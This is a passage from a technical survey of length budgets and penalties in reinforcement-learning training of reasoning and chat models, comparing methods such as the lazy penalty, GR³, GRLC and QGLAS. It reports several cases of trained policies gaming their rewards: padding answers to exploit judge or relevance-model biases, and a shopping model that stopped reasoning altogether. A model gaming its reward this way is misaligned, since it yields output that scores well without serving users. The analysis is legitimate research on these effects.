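A length budget can do far more damage while a policy is still learning to reason. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, propose a "lazy" penalty to avoid this. In an earlier version of the paper, *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization* (2025), they applied Kimi k1.5's length term from the first step. In three mathematics set-ups, answers shrank to 8 or 9 tokens and accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero. On logic puzzles, answers collapsed even when they cut the term's weight to a hundredth. Kimi's developers had added the term only after a period of ordinary training.

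The lazy penalty applies only to correct answers that exceed the shortest correct answer to the same problem by more than a tolerance of 50 to 200 tokens. It switches off when the accuracy of the current batch falls below the best so far by more than a margin of two to five points, and resumes when accuracy recovers.

The next table gives final accuracy and length. The mathematics rows are named after the public training projects whose set-ups Yuan and colleagues copied. Their version of ThinkPrune used a cosine-shaped reward.

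| Setting | No budget | Lazy penalty | Arora and Zanette | ThinkPrune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 79%, 2,632 | 93%, 535 | 68%, 843 | 76%, 793 |
| DeepScaleR | 47.2%, 3,072 | 48.0%, 1,700 | 35.5%, 1,537 | 45.8%, 1,621 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 43.0%, 840 | 42.9%, 670 | 37.8%, 655 | 40.6%, 682 |
| SimpleRL-Reason | 42.2%, 791 | 43.9%, 620 | 32.2%, 532 | 39.1%, 598 |

These runs differ only in the budget, so comparing them gives compression rates of 80% on the puzzles and 45%, 20% and 22% on mathematics. The paper's headline figures of 40% and 33% are averages over training, when answers were still changing. The small differences in mathematics accuracy mean little, since one AIME problem out of 30 changes that benchmark's score by 3.3 points. The 14-point gain on puzzles is too large to dismiss this way, but part of it may come from the 4,096-token limit on answers, which the unbudgeted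 policy would have hit more often because its answers averaged 2,632 tokens.

The tolerance and the batch-accuracy condition both seem to help preserve accuracy. On the puzzles, answers became shorter but less accurate when Yuan and colleagues set the tolerance to zero, and also when they applied the penalty regardless of batch accuracy.

These results seem to conflict with DLER's finding that the choice of penalty hardly matters. On DeepScaleR, two gated penalties with similar final lengths differ by more than 12 points. The optimiser may explain this conflict too. Arora and Zanette designed their penalty for an algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation, but Yuan and colleagues used GRPO for the mathematics runs, where that division magnifies the penalty whenever every attempt is right. The tolerance band in the lazy penalty reduces this effect, because answers of nearly the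 same length earn the same reward. DLER discards groups in which every attempt is right. A careful penalty probably matters more under ordinary GRPO than under an optimiser that already removes GRPO's worst effects.

### Whether there is a best length

Nohara and colleagues looked for the length at which accuracy peaks. They trained many policies with matched set-ups, varying the type and strength of the length control, and plotted each policy's accuracy against its average length. They used three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters and four mathematics benchmarks, and added two programming benchmarks for one of the models.

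In many of these settings, accuracy rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, which scored 24.7% at about 6,600 tokens but 19.5% with no length penalty, when its answers ran to more than 12,000 tokens. The 1.5B model showed a peak on all four mathematics benchmarks and both programming ones. L1's accuracy rose steadily, probably because its length targets, which stopped at 3,600 tokens, covered only the rising part of the curve.

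AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics sets, was an exception for two of the models, whose accuracy rose with length over the whole range, from 27.4% to 35.6% for one and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the other. Qwen3-1.7B was another exception, as its run without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised run. The best length, where one exists, depends on the model and the set of problems, so developers have to search for it.

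The decline for very long outputs remained when Nohara and colleagues doubled the evaluation limit to 64,000 tokens, so truncation does not explain it. Policies with very short outputs still did worse when every run had the same computing time, so their weakness did not come from training on fewer tokens.

To explain the peak, Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem. The share of problems on which the most common answer was right, which they call mode accuracy, kept rising with length even where ordinary accuracy fell, but the sampled answers became more scattered around the most common one.

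A longer policy can be less accurate on single attempts but more accurate under a majority vote. Suppose a short policy solves problem A on 90% of attempts and problem B on 30%, and gives the same wrong answer to B on 60%. Its average accuracy is 60%, and its most common answer is right on only one of the two problems. A longer policy solves A on 65% of attempts and B on 45%, and its errors are scattered over many different answers. Its average accuracy is 55%, but its most common answer is right on both problems. A product that shows one answer therefore does best at the length where average accuracy peaks, while a system that takes a majority vote can gain from longer reasoning.

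### One budget for all problems or one for each

A single length limit for all problems seems crude, because the best length varies with difficulty. In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) compared a single limit with separate budgets on 3,000 mathematics problems with eight stored attempts each. Correct answers were about 2,300 tokens long on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones. Under the single limit, about 52% of the problems gave no training signal, because all eight attempts earned the same score. Giving each problem its own budget, set at the 30th percentile of the lengths of its correct answers, reduced this share to about 1%.

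The 1% figure makes per-problem budgets look better than they are. Only 48% of the problems had the signal that a developer wants, with at least two correct attempts of different lengths. The model failed all eight attempts on 17.4% of the problems, and most of these apparently counted as having a signal even though every answer was wrong. A missing signal is also less serious than it sounds. Nearly half of DLER's prompts lacked one at the start, and DLER replaced them, which required extra sampling.

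Jayabahu and Adeleke then trained a 7B model with both kinds of budget. The per-problem budgets started at the median length of the correct answers and tightened towards the earliest point at which the model would be right if forced to answer. The table gives results on AMC contest problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.813 | 6,280 | |
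| Global length penalty | 0.803 | 5,911 | −5.9% |
| Per-problem budget, best run | 0.830 | 5,996 | −4.5% |
| Per-problem budget, full data | 0.792 | 6,264 | −0.3% |

Jayabahu and Adeleke conclude that the global penalty beat every per-problem budget. It did produce shorter answers, but the best per-problem run was 2.7 points more accurate. That difference could be chance, since they estimate the variation between training runs at about 2 points and the sampling error at about 4. The difference in length is only 85 tokens. The experiment doesn't settle which kind of budget is better, because neither had much effect.

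Under the global penalty, the mean output length fell, but the median rose from 4,100 tokens to 4,414. The reduction was concentrated in the 6.6% of attempts in which the model had settled on the right answer and then reasoned on to a wrong one. These attempts continued for 6,369 tokens past the right answer before training and 2,289 after training. Jayabahu and Adeleke infer that a single reward for a 5,000-token answer can only trim the longest outputs, because it doesn't indicate where the model should have stopped. Their own method instead adjusts the model's internal activations, and shortens reasoning by 20% to 24% without reinforcement learning.

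DLER is strong evidence against such a general conclusion. With one reward per answer and the same 7B model, it shortened AMC outputs by two-thirds and the reasoning in correct AIME answers by more than half. The small effects in *The Halt Vector* are probably specific to its training runs.

DLER also includes a more successful trial of budgets that vary by problem. In 150 further steps, Liu and colleagues lowered the cap to 2,000 tokens on problems that the policy solved at least half the time and kept it at 4,000 on the rest. Average length fell by another 15% for the 1.5B model, with about the same accuracy, and by 10% for the 7B model, whose AIME accuracy fell from 55.6% to 53.9%. Some of the reduction may come from the extra steps, but the results suggest that adapting the budget to difficulty can shorten answers modestly even after a global cap has worked.

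### What carries over to judged tasks

The lessons about the optimiser should carry over best, because GRPO magnifies small length terms under any reward. The danger of penalising length before a policy has learned the task should also carry over, and so should the need to check medians as well as means.

DLER's cap and filter depend on a right-or-wrong score. A solution cut off before its final answer is marked wrong, but a judge can give most of the marks to an essay that lacks its last paragraph. A developer could still give the truncated essay zero reward, but that would punish good writing for its length alone. The filter would also have little to discard, because graded scores rarely tie exactly.

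The lazy penalty switches on or off depending on accuracy. On a task scored by a judge, a developer would have to use the judge's score instead. If that score rises with length, shortening the answers lowers it, which switches the penalty off, and the answers get longer again. Yuan and colleagues limit their method to tasks where reasoning leads to a short, definite answer, and advise against using it for creative writing.

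Some benefits of short reasoning also depend on having an answer that can be checked. Liu and colleagues generated 256 short attempts at each AIME problem in about 85 seconds, and for 83% of the problems at least one was right. The original model took 221 seconds to reach the same rate with 16 long attempts. The speedup helps only if something can pick out the right attempt. A majority vote can do this when many attempts end in the same number, but it doesn't work for essays because no two have the same text.

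## Budget trials on open-ended tasks with graded scores

Open-ended tasks have no right-or-wrong verdict that could switch off a length budget when an answer fails. Three methods try to control length without such a verdict. NVIDIA adds a length term to a judge's scores. Li and colleagues, who presented their method GR³ at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, multiply the score by a length factor. Weng and colleagues don't change the score and instead adjust the advantage. In its own developers' trials, each method cut length by 30% or more with little or no apparent loss of quality. But when Weng and colleagues ran all three under the same conditions, the first two lost between a quarter and a third of the gains from training.

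### GRLC: a length term added to a judge's scores

*Nemotron 3 Nano* describes NVIDIA's method, group relative length control (GRLC). The scorer is a language model that NVIDIA trained on preference data to compare two answers. It reasons about both, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and ranks the pair to break ties. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt. NVIDIA arranges them in a ring and compares each one only with its two neighbours, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. An answer's base reward is its average score from its two comparisons.

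GRLC measures the reasoning and the visible answer separately. For each part, it uses a version of the Kimi k1.5 length term. The weight $w_i$ falls evenly from 1 for the shortest in the group to 0 for the longest, and subtracting the group's average weight $\bar w$ makes the adjustments sum to zero:

$$R_i = R_i^{\text{base}} + 0.5\,(w_i^{\text{reasoning}} - \bar w^{\text{reasoning}}) + 0.5\,(w_i^{\text{answer}} - \bar w^{\text{answer}})$$

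GRLC applies this length term regardless of an answer's quality. An answer with the shortest reasoning and the shortest visible text scores one point more from it than an answer with the longest of both. To favour answers that are both short and good, NVIDIA adds a bonus of 0.5 for the shortest reasoning and another 0.5 for the shortest visible answer. Each bonus applies only if the answer's base reward reaches the group's 80th percentile.

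NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy, but gives no figures for a matching run without GRLC. It later reused both the adjustment and the bonus in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a different scoring scheme, which compares every answer with a fixed one from another model, and adds a small penalty on reasoning length.

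*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) reports that a small conversational model's reasoning and visible answers both grew considerably during training. Stronger group-relative penalties helped control the growth. The developers then found that alternately tightening and loosening the length controls improved accuracy while keeping answers shorter, which suggests that constant pressure had reduced accuracy.

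### Why GR³ multiplies instead of adding

Suppose a full answer of 400 tokens scores 0.8 and a dismissive ten-token reply scores 0.1. A penalty of 0.002 per token cuts their scores to 0 and 0.08, so the dismissive reply now ranks higher. A weaker penalty would avoid this reversal, but the policy could still earn reward by shortening its answers without improving them. Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty at several strengths, and at every strength answers shrank rapidly and the task reward got worse.

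GR³, short for group relative reward rescaling, uses

$$\hat R_i = R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha L_i/\bar L}$$

where $\bar L$ is the group's average length and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 0.33$, the full answer earns 0.49 and the brush-off 0.10. The factor is never above 1, so brevity cannot earn a bad answer more than its own score.

Li and colleagues derive the difference from the centred reward, which is the reward minus the group's average and determines the sign of the advantage. Let $S$ be a length term that is higher for shorter answers, with average $\mu_S$, and let $\mu_R$ be the average score. Adding the term with weight $\lambda$ gives a centred reward of

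$$(R - \mu_R) + \lambda(S - \mu_S)$$

The length part has the same weight $\lambda$ for every answer, good or bad. To see what multiplication does, write $S$ as $\mu_S + (S - \mu_S)$, so that $RS = \mu_S R + R(S - \mu_S)$. The average of $RS$ is $\mu_R\mu_S + \sigma_{RS}$, where $\sigma_{RS}$ is the covariance of score and length term. Subtracting this average gives

$$\mu_S(R - \mu_R) + R(S - \mu_S) - \sigma_{RS}$$

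The length part is now weighted by $R$, so it is zero for an answer that scores 0, counts fully for one that scores 1, and counts partially for scores in between. Li and colleagues call this a soft gate. The last term is the same for every answer in the group.

GR³ measures length relative to the group's average length rather than the standard deviation, which avoids the oversensitivity of Arora and Zanette's penalty on easy prompts. If the average is 400 tokens, correct answers of 398 and 402 tokens receive rewards of 0.753 and 0.751.

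### Choosing the strength

Ideally, a length factor would never give a top-scoring answer a negative advantage. Li and colleagues prove that this generally can't be avoided when most of a group reaches the top score. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, the group's average reward is close to the average for correct answers, so the longest correct answers get below-average rewards however small $\alpha$ is.

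They settle for protecting a typical good answer, one with the group's highest score $R_{\max}$ and average length. Its length factor is $1/(1+\alpha)$, so its advantage stays non-negative if

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1+\alpha} \ge \text{mean}(\hat R_1, \dots, \hat R_G)$$

Even this fails when every answer has the top score and their lengths differ, because the factor falls more steeply at short lengths than at long ones. With $\alpha = 0.33$, two correct answers of 200 and 600 tokens earn 0.858 and 0.669, an average of 0.764, but a correct answer of the average length, 400 tokens, would earn only 0.752. Li and colleagues discard such groups. They then test candidate values of $\alpha$ early in training and keep the largest one that consistently satisfies the condition in at least about 99.9% of groups.

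On mathematics this led to $\alpha = 0.33$. A 1.5-billion-parameter model then scored 45.2% on AIME 2024 with 8,381 tokens per problem, compared with 39.6% and 13,054 tokens under ordinary GRPO. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 cut the length to 6,316 tokens but lowered accuracy to 34.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model also improved, from 57.1% to 60.1%, while its output shrank from 11,079 tokens to 7,923.

### GR³ on chat

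For chat, Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with the built-in reasoning switched off. They took prompts from Chatbot Arena and scored the answers with Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model Yin and colleagues used. They then subtracted a reference answer's score from each answer's score and used a sigmoid function to convert the difference to a value between 0 and 1. The table gives benchmark scores and average length in tokens. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length, unlike the Arena-Hard scores.

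| Model and training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6, 1,139 | 40.1, 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8, 2,374 | 33.9, 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9, 1,377 | 44.1, 859 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2, 1,171 | 50.2, 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6, 2,343 | 53.5, 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8, 1,178 | 55.8, 765 |

On Arena-Hard, the larger model scored slightly higher with GR³ than with ordinary GRPO, and its answers stayed at almost exactly their original length, a compression rate of 50%. Inflation was clearest in the smaller model, whose length-corrected AlpacaEval score was lower after ordinary GRPO than before training.

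The GR³ answers grew longer and then shorter during training. Li and colleagues interpret this as the policy improving its answers first and trimming them later. The way they scaled the scores may also have contributed.

### A second comparison of adding and multiplying

*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that predicts what an online shopper will search for next. Its developers compared several length controls under a graded score, which combined agreement with the shopper's actual search, support in the shopper's earlier behaviour, and a judge's rating. The length budget applied only to the reasoning, and every run started from the same model.

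| Length control | Quality | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 65.5% | 52 |
| None | 73.2% | 62 |
| Added penalty on all answers | 64.8% | 0 |
| Quality threshold and one fixed budget | 74.0% | 42 |
| Quality threshold and a budget per prompt | 75.2% | 24 |
| The same, with a penalty weight that adapts | 75.7% | 20 |
| Multiplied score with protected ranking | 78.6% | 14 |

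Partway through training, the added penalty seemed to be working, with 72.8% quality and six tokens of reasoning. By the end, the model had stopped producing any reasoning. The judge rated fluency higher than in the run without a penalty (0.806 against 0.764) but rated the prediction's fit with the shopper's behaviour far lower (0.388 against 0.762), so a judge that scored mainly style would have missed the failure.

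The best design multiplies quality by a factor that shrinks the further the reasoning runs over budget. It also weakens this penalty whenever it would rank a clearly worse answer above a better one. The experiment introduced both features together, so it does not show how much the multiplication contributed on its own. The same evaluator supplied the training reward and the final quality scores, so some of the improvement could come from the model exploiting the evaluator's mistakes.

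Quality thresholds worked here, although they did worse than ordinary GRPO in Li and colleagues' chat experiments. One possible reason for the difference is that the developers here tuned the threshold for precision and penalised only reasoning above the budget.

### How a length term reverses an advantage

Weng and colleagues object to putting length into the reward at all, whether by adding or multiplying. If each score $r_i$ changes by $\delta_i$, the centred reward becomes

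$$(r_i - \bar r) + (\delta_i - \bar\delta)$$

An answer can therefore lose its positive advantage even when its own reward does not change. Suppose it scores 0.02 above the group's average, and length bonuses for other answers raise that average by 0.03. The answer is now 0.01 below average, so the update makes it less likely.

Graded scores make this common because many answers score close to the average. Using GR³ with $\alpha = 0.3$, Weng and colleagues measured flip rates of 11.73% under graded scores and 0.30% under pass-or-fail scores. The graded figure is the average of 5.08% under a learned reward model, 18.56% under a rubric judge and 11.54% under a judge without a rubric.

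To test whether the flips harmed the policy, they trained Qwen3-4B with GR³ again and changed only the flipped advantages. Ordinary GR³ kept 75.5% of the quality gain from training without a budget. Setting the flipped advantages to zero raised this to 86.8%, reversing their sign raised it to 83.6%, and restoring their original values raised it to 80.0%, all at similar compression. The flips therefore did some harm, but restoring the original advantages helped least, so the scorer's original scores for these borderline answers may not have been very informative either.

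### QGLAS: quality sets the sign, length adjusts the size

Weng and colleagues' method, quality-gated length advantage shaping (QGLAS), calculates advantages from quality scores alone and then adds a bonus:

$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \lambda h_i$$

Only answers with a positive advantage can receive the bonus. Let $L_{\text{ref}}$ be the average length of those answers. For each of them,

$$h_i = \min\!\left(1,\; \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{L_{\text{ref}} - L_i}{0.5\,L_{\text{ref}}}\right)\right)$$

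An answer 10% shorter than the reference length gets $h = 0.2$, and one at least 50% shorter gets the maximum of 1. Longer answers get neither a bonus nor a penalty. The bonus is never negative and goes only to answers with positive advantages, so it cannot change an advantage's sign.

The strength $\lambda$ depends on how clearly the scores separate the good answers. Let $s_{\text{all}}$ be the distance from the group's lower quartile to its highest score, and $s_+$ the range of scores among answers with positive advantages. In the main setting, as long as $s_+$ is no larger than $s_{\text{all}}$,

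$$\lambda = 0.3\,(2s_{\text{all}} - s_+)$$

$\lambda$ is $0.6\,s_{\text{all}}$ when the good answers all score the same, and half that when the spread of their scores equals $s_{\text{all}}$. Brevity therefore counts most when the good answers have similar scores. When an algorithm divides advantages by the standard deviation of the scores, QGLAS divides $\lambda$ by it too.

The bonus can still change the order of answers within the positive set. Under the learned reward model, it reversed 12.3% of the pairs whose advantages were closest together and none of those furthest apart.

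### Comparison at matched compression

A weak budget usually looks harmless because it changes little, so a fair comparison needs similar amounts of shortening. Weng and colleagues trained each method at several strengths and compared settings with compression rates of about 30%. They measured quality-gain retention, the share of the improvement from training that survives the budget:

$$\text{QGR} = \frac{S_{\text{budget}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{no budget}} - S_{\text{start}}}$$

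Here $S$ is the average score over three benchmarks: IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, and the hard-prompt and creative-writing parts of Arena-Hard. The 13,000 training prompts cover instruction following, writing and decision support, and come from an earlier paper, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Skywork-Reward-V2 supplied the scores. Lengths include reasoning.

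| Policy and method | Tokens | Compression rate | Average score | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 3,792 | | 20.46 | |
| No budget | 4,207 | | 32.04 | 100% |
| GR³ | 2,824 | 32.9% | 29.20 | 75.5% |
| GRLC | 2,877 | 31.6% | 29.14 | 74.9% |
| QGLAS | 2,845 | 32.4% | 32.28 | 102.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash before training | 6,571 | | 42.95 | |
| No budget | 7,199 | | 60.30 | 100% |
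| GR³ | 4,780 | 33.6% | 55.14 | 70.2% |
| GRLC | 4,935 | 31.5% | 54.80 | 68.3% |
| QGLAS | 4,904 | 31.9% | 60.03 | 98.4% |

The Qwen results are averages over three training runs, and QGLAS led GR³ by at least two points in each run. The GLM results come from single runs. QGLAS also kept 99.4% of the gain whether the training reward came from a judge with a rubric or one without, with compression rates of 28% and 29% respectively.

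Stronger compression reduced quality under QGLAS. At a compression rate of 46%, QGLAS kept only 74% of the gain on Qwen3-4B, about the same share as GR³ kept at a rate of 33%.

Preserving signs explains only part of the advantage. With the same $\lambda$ for every group, QGLAS still preserved every sign but kept 82.0% of the gain. With the adaptive strength but no restrictions on where length can have an effect, it kept 60.0%. Removing one restriction at a time lowered retention less, to 74.6% when answers with negative advantages could receive bonuses, 83.4% when the longer good answers were penalised, and 87.9% when the bonus was moved from the advantage to the reward.

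Retention is an average that depends mostly on creative writing, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the net gain from training without a budget. That training raised Qwen3-4B's creative-writing score from 16.5 to 48.2 and its hard-prompt score from 15.6 to 21.0, but lowered its IFBench score from 29.2 to 26.9. QGLAS's retention exceeds 100% because it scored 2.3 points higher on creative writing than training without a budget, which outweighed small losses on the other two benchmarks.

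### Why GR³ looks free in one trial and costly in the other

The most important difference between the trials is how much excess length there was to remove. In Li and colleagues' Qwen3-8B run, training without a budget doubled the length of answers, so a compression rate of 50% only returned them to their original length. In Weng and colleagues' Qwen3-4B run, length grew by just 11%, so a compression rate of 33% left answers 26% shorter than before training. The first trial mainly tested whether GR³ prevents inflation, and the second tested whether it can also make answers shorter than they were before training. The mildest setting in the second trial, a compression rate of 17%, kept 94% of the gain.

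Li and colleagues switched reasoning off, so GR³ shortened only visible answers, whereas Weng and colleagues' token counts include reasoning, some of which may have been necessary. Li and colleagues trained on ordinary chat prompts and tested on chat, while Weng and colleagues' training and test prompts included detailed instructions and long writing tasks. Li and colleagues' larger model also scored above 90 on Arena-Hard, which left less room for a difference to show.

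Li and colleagues list a length-penalty strength of $\alpha = 0.33$ for mathematics but only 0.00133 for chat, less than a two-hundredth of the 0.3 in Weng and colleagues' main comparison. With the chat value, an answer at 80% of the average length earns only about 0.0005 more reward than one at 120%, if both score close to 1.

Such a tiny advantage can still matter because the sigmoid function flattens out at large leads. When two answers lead the reference answer by 0 and 1 points, their rewards are 0.50 and 0.73, and length is irrelevant. At leads of 8 and 9 points, the rewards are 0.99966 and 0.99988, so the length factor can decide which answer wins, and GRPO then scales up the small difference. If the policy came to outscore the reference by a wide margin, length pressure would be weak at first and strong later, which would fit the rise and fall in length that Li and colleagues saw.

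Weng and colleagues prevented this by using the group's median score as the reference, which keeps rewards centred near 0.5. They also halved the score differences before applying the sigmoid, and their optimiser did not divide by the standard deviation. They therefore needed a much larger $\alpha$, which put pressure on length from the start.

Li and colleagues' calibration rule would not have prevented the loss of quality. Every strength that Weng and colleagues tried, up to $\alpha = 0.6$, satisfied the rule's condition in at least 99.9% of groups. The rule selects the largest such value, so it would have set $\alpha$ to 0.6 or higher. At 0.6, GR³ kept only 45% of the gain.

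GRLC's settings also differed. NVIDIA's weight of 0.5 is an eighth of the range of helpfulness scores, while the weight of 0.2 in the matched comparison is a fifth of the range of rewards. The nearest equivalents to NVIDIA's setting would be weights of 0.1 and 0.15, which kept 94% and 84% of the gain. This conversion is rough because the spread of scores within each group matters more than the full range.

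### The four answers again

In the earlier example, longer answers have lower quality but higher biased scores. The table shows each answer's advantage, after dividing by the standard deviation, under GR³ at two strengths and under QGLAS in its main setting.

| Length | Quality | Biased score | No budget | GR³, α = 0.2 | GR³, α = 0.3 | QGLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −1.34 | −1.38 | +1.40 | −1.34 |
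| 300 | 0.55 | 0.85 | −0.45 | −0.40 | +0.38 | −0.45 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.45 | +0.49 | −0.50 | +0.66 |
| 500 | 0.45 | 0.95 | +1.34 | +1.30 | −1.28 | +1.34 |

Under GR³, all four rewards tie at exactly 0.70 when $\alpha$ is 0.25. Below that value, the longest answer gets the highest reward. Above it, the shortest answer does, which is also the best. GR³ can therefore fully correct the biased scorer by flipping the sign of every advantage. Weng and colleagues' diagnostic would count these four corrections as reversals.

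The calibration rule doesn't help find the right strength. In this group, its condition holds at strengths of 0.2, 0.3 and even 10, because it protects a hypothetical 350-token answer that scores 0.95. The real answer with that score has 500 tokens.

QGLAS keeps the sign of every advantage, so it also keeps the scorer's errors. Only the answers of 400 and 500 tokens have positive advantages, so the reference length is 450 and the 400-token answer receives the bonus, even though it is longer than the group's average. In the simplified update from the earlier example, expected length would rise from 350 tokens to about 361, the same as with no budget. QGLAS would not reinforce the two best answers at any strength setting.

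If the scores were accurate and the longer answers were better, GR³ at 0.3 would reverse a correct ranking, while QGLAS would preserve it. Neither method can distinguish a biased preference for length from a justified one. Weng and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They assume that the quality reward is a useful guide and treat repairing a bad one as a separate problem. In real groups, unlike this one, length does not correlate perfectly with the score, so QGLAS can shorten answers by favouring the shorter of several good ones.

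### Judges in training and in testing

Both research groups trained their chat policies against a learned reward model and measured most of the results with a judge. If the reward model and the judge both give higher scores for the same superficial feature, training adds that feature and the evaluation counts it as quality. A length budget that preserves the feature then scores higher on quality-gain retention.

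Weng and colleagues checked whether length was such a feature. Training without a budget raised Qwen3-4B's score on the hard prompts by 5.4 points, but the gain was only 1.6 points after a correction for length. Most of the apparent gain on that benchmark therefore came with longer output. But the comparison of methods hardly changes when the corrected scores replace the two Arena-Hard scores in the calculation. GR³ then keeps 77% of the average gain, GRLC 74% and QGLAS 107%. A second judge, from a different developer, ranked the methods in the same order.

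GPT-4.1 compared outputs from QGLAS and GR³ directly, on a scale where 50 means no preference. QGLAS scored 58.7 on hard prompts and 65.9 on creative writing. The outputs were similar in length, so length bias in the judge can't explain QGLAS's lead, but a stylistic bias shared by the judge and the reward model could.

IFBench provides some evidence that doesn't rely on a judge, because a program can check whether its instructions were followed. Compared with training without a budget, QGLAS lost about one point on IFBench with both policies, while GR³ and GRLC lost between 1.8 and 3.6. The ranking of QGLAS above the other two therefore does not depend entirely on judges. But training with the reward model had already lowered IFBench scores, by 2.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 12.9 for GLM-4.7-Flash, so there was no gain on this benchmark for a budget to preserve. The choice of scorer made more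 difference than the choice of budget. When a rubric judge supplied the reward instead of the reward model, Qwen3-4B's IFBench score rose by 3.9 points, though its creative writing improved much less.

Neither group had people compare the budgeted answers with the longer ones, but *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* did measure length against human writing. The prompts in its brevity benchmark call for concise replies. Replies no longer than a human-written reference get high marks for length, and a judge scores quality separately. The trained model averaged 82.5 on the two measures combined, compared with 80.0 for the model it started from.

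## Experiments on the side effects of length budgets

A length budget can make answers worse in three ways. Answers can lose content the reader needed, such as a reasoning step or a fact, or keep the content but become harder to read. They can also become less honest, if a model's written reasoning no longer reflects how it reached its answer. The evidence is strongest for lost content, which researchers have measured against answer keys, human labels and checklists on several kinds of task. The evidence on readability comes mainly from one small training experiment without human readers. The main study of honesty found a loss of honesty in most cases, but much of that loss did not come from missing reasoning.

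### Factuality rewards and lost content

Penalising length can lower accuracy. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports that a per-token penalty cut a small model's solutions to grade-school problems from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy from 53.9% to 35.6%. Open-ended answers can lose content even when the reward has no length term. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two models not to make unsupported claims. An answer earned a reward of 1 if a judge found no unsupported or contradicted sentence in it, and 0 otherwise.

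This reward acts as a hidden length penalty. If each factual sentence has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with 5 such sentences earns the reward 77% of the time and one with 20 earns it 36%. The reward also does not penalize omissions. In early runs with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, answers shrank sharply within a few training steps.

The researchers first added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. This ruled out the very shortest answers, but answers still lost content. On questions about a supplied document, Qwen3-4B's answers fell from about 9.5 factual sentences to 4.6. The share of answers with no unsupported sentence rose from 44% to 81%, but coverage, scored on a checklist of what a good answer to each question should include, fell from 60% to 43%.

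The more successful remedy added coverage to the reward:

$$r = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,P$$

Here $G$ is the original all-or-nothing reward, $C$ is coverage, and $P$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model. The table gives averages over four factual benchmarks, plus a win rate on creative writing, which the training did not target.

| Model and reward | Fully supported | Coverage | Factual sentences | Creative-writing win rate |
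|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek 8B before training | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 | 4.6% |
| Support only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 | 1.6% |
| Coverage only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 | 5.6% |
| Combined | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 | 5.8% |

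The combined reward still favours caution. Excluding the small preference term, a fully supported answer that covers a quarter of the required points scores 0.58, while one that covers all of them but has a single unsupported sentence scores 0.32. The original reward gave zero to every answer with an unsupported sentence, but the combined reward gives these answers more when they cover more of the required points.

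Both models improved on their starting versions in support, coverage and creative writing. The DeepSeek model wrote slightly fewer factual sentences than before training, so its better coverage did not come from saying more, but Qwen3-4B's answers got longer. The test checklists were made by the same procedure as the training ones, which gives an advantage to any reward that includes coverage. The creative-writing test avoids that problem, although its judge may favour longer text.

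### Excess length beyond a hard cap

TikTok's search engine uses a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite queries that people enter just after watching a video. If someone watches a video on bicycle repair and then searches for "chain", the model might write "fix bicycle chain". In *CoRe*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) train the model with a reward from the relevance model that the search engine already uses to rank videos. A rewrite scores well if it leads the relevance model to rate videos that people clicked above ignored and random ones. The search engine uses at most 30 tokens of a rewrite, so the developers cap rewrites at that length before scoring them.

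During a pilot, the average rewrite got longer week after week and the share that hit the cap rose sharply, while the reward kept improving. Wen and colleagues found two causes. Below the cap, the policy had learned to add phrases naming several things the user might want. The relevance model scores a video slightly higher when it shares words with the query, and the clicked videos covered a wider range of interests than the ignored ones, so the extra phrases raised the scores of clicked videos more. At the cap, the policy lost no reward by continuing to write, because the relevance model scored only the first 30 tokens and a truncated query, unlike a truncated mathematics solution, can still score well.

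The developers added two mild penalties:

$$r' = r \cdot \min\!\left(\frac{25}{L},\, 1\right)^{0.05} \cdot 0.98^{\,c}$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the rewrite hit the cap and 0 otherwise. A 30-token rewrite that hits the cap loses only about 3% of its reward. This can still matter, because the training method compares the two highest-scoring of 30 rewrites with the two lowest, and a small penalty can change which rewrites those are.

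Wen and colleagues trained two models on the same week of data, one with the penalties and one without. The penalties cut the average rewrite from 27.6 tokens to 22.9 and the share of rewrites that hit the cap from 82% to 38%. Relevance to the clicked videos, which is measured without the penalties, rose from 0.374 to 0.394, so the extra words had made the queries slightly worse. Wen and colleagues ran this comparison only once.

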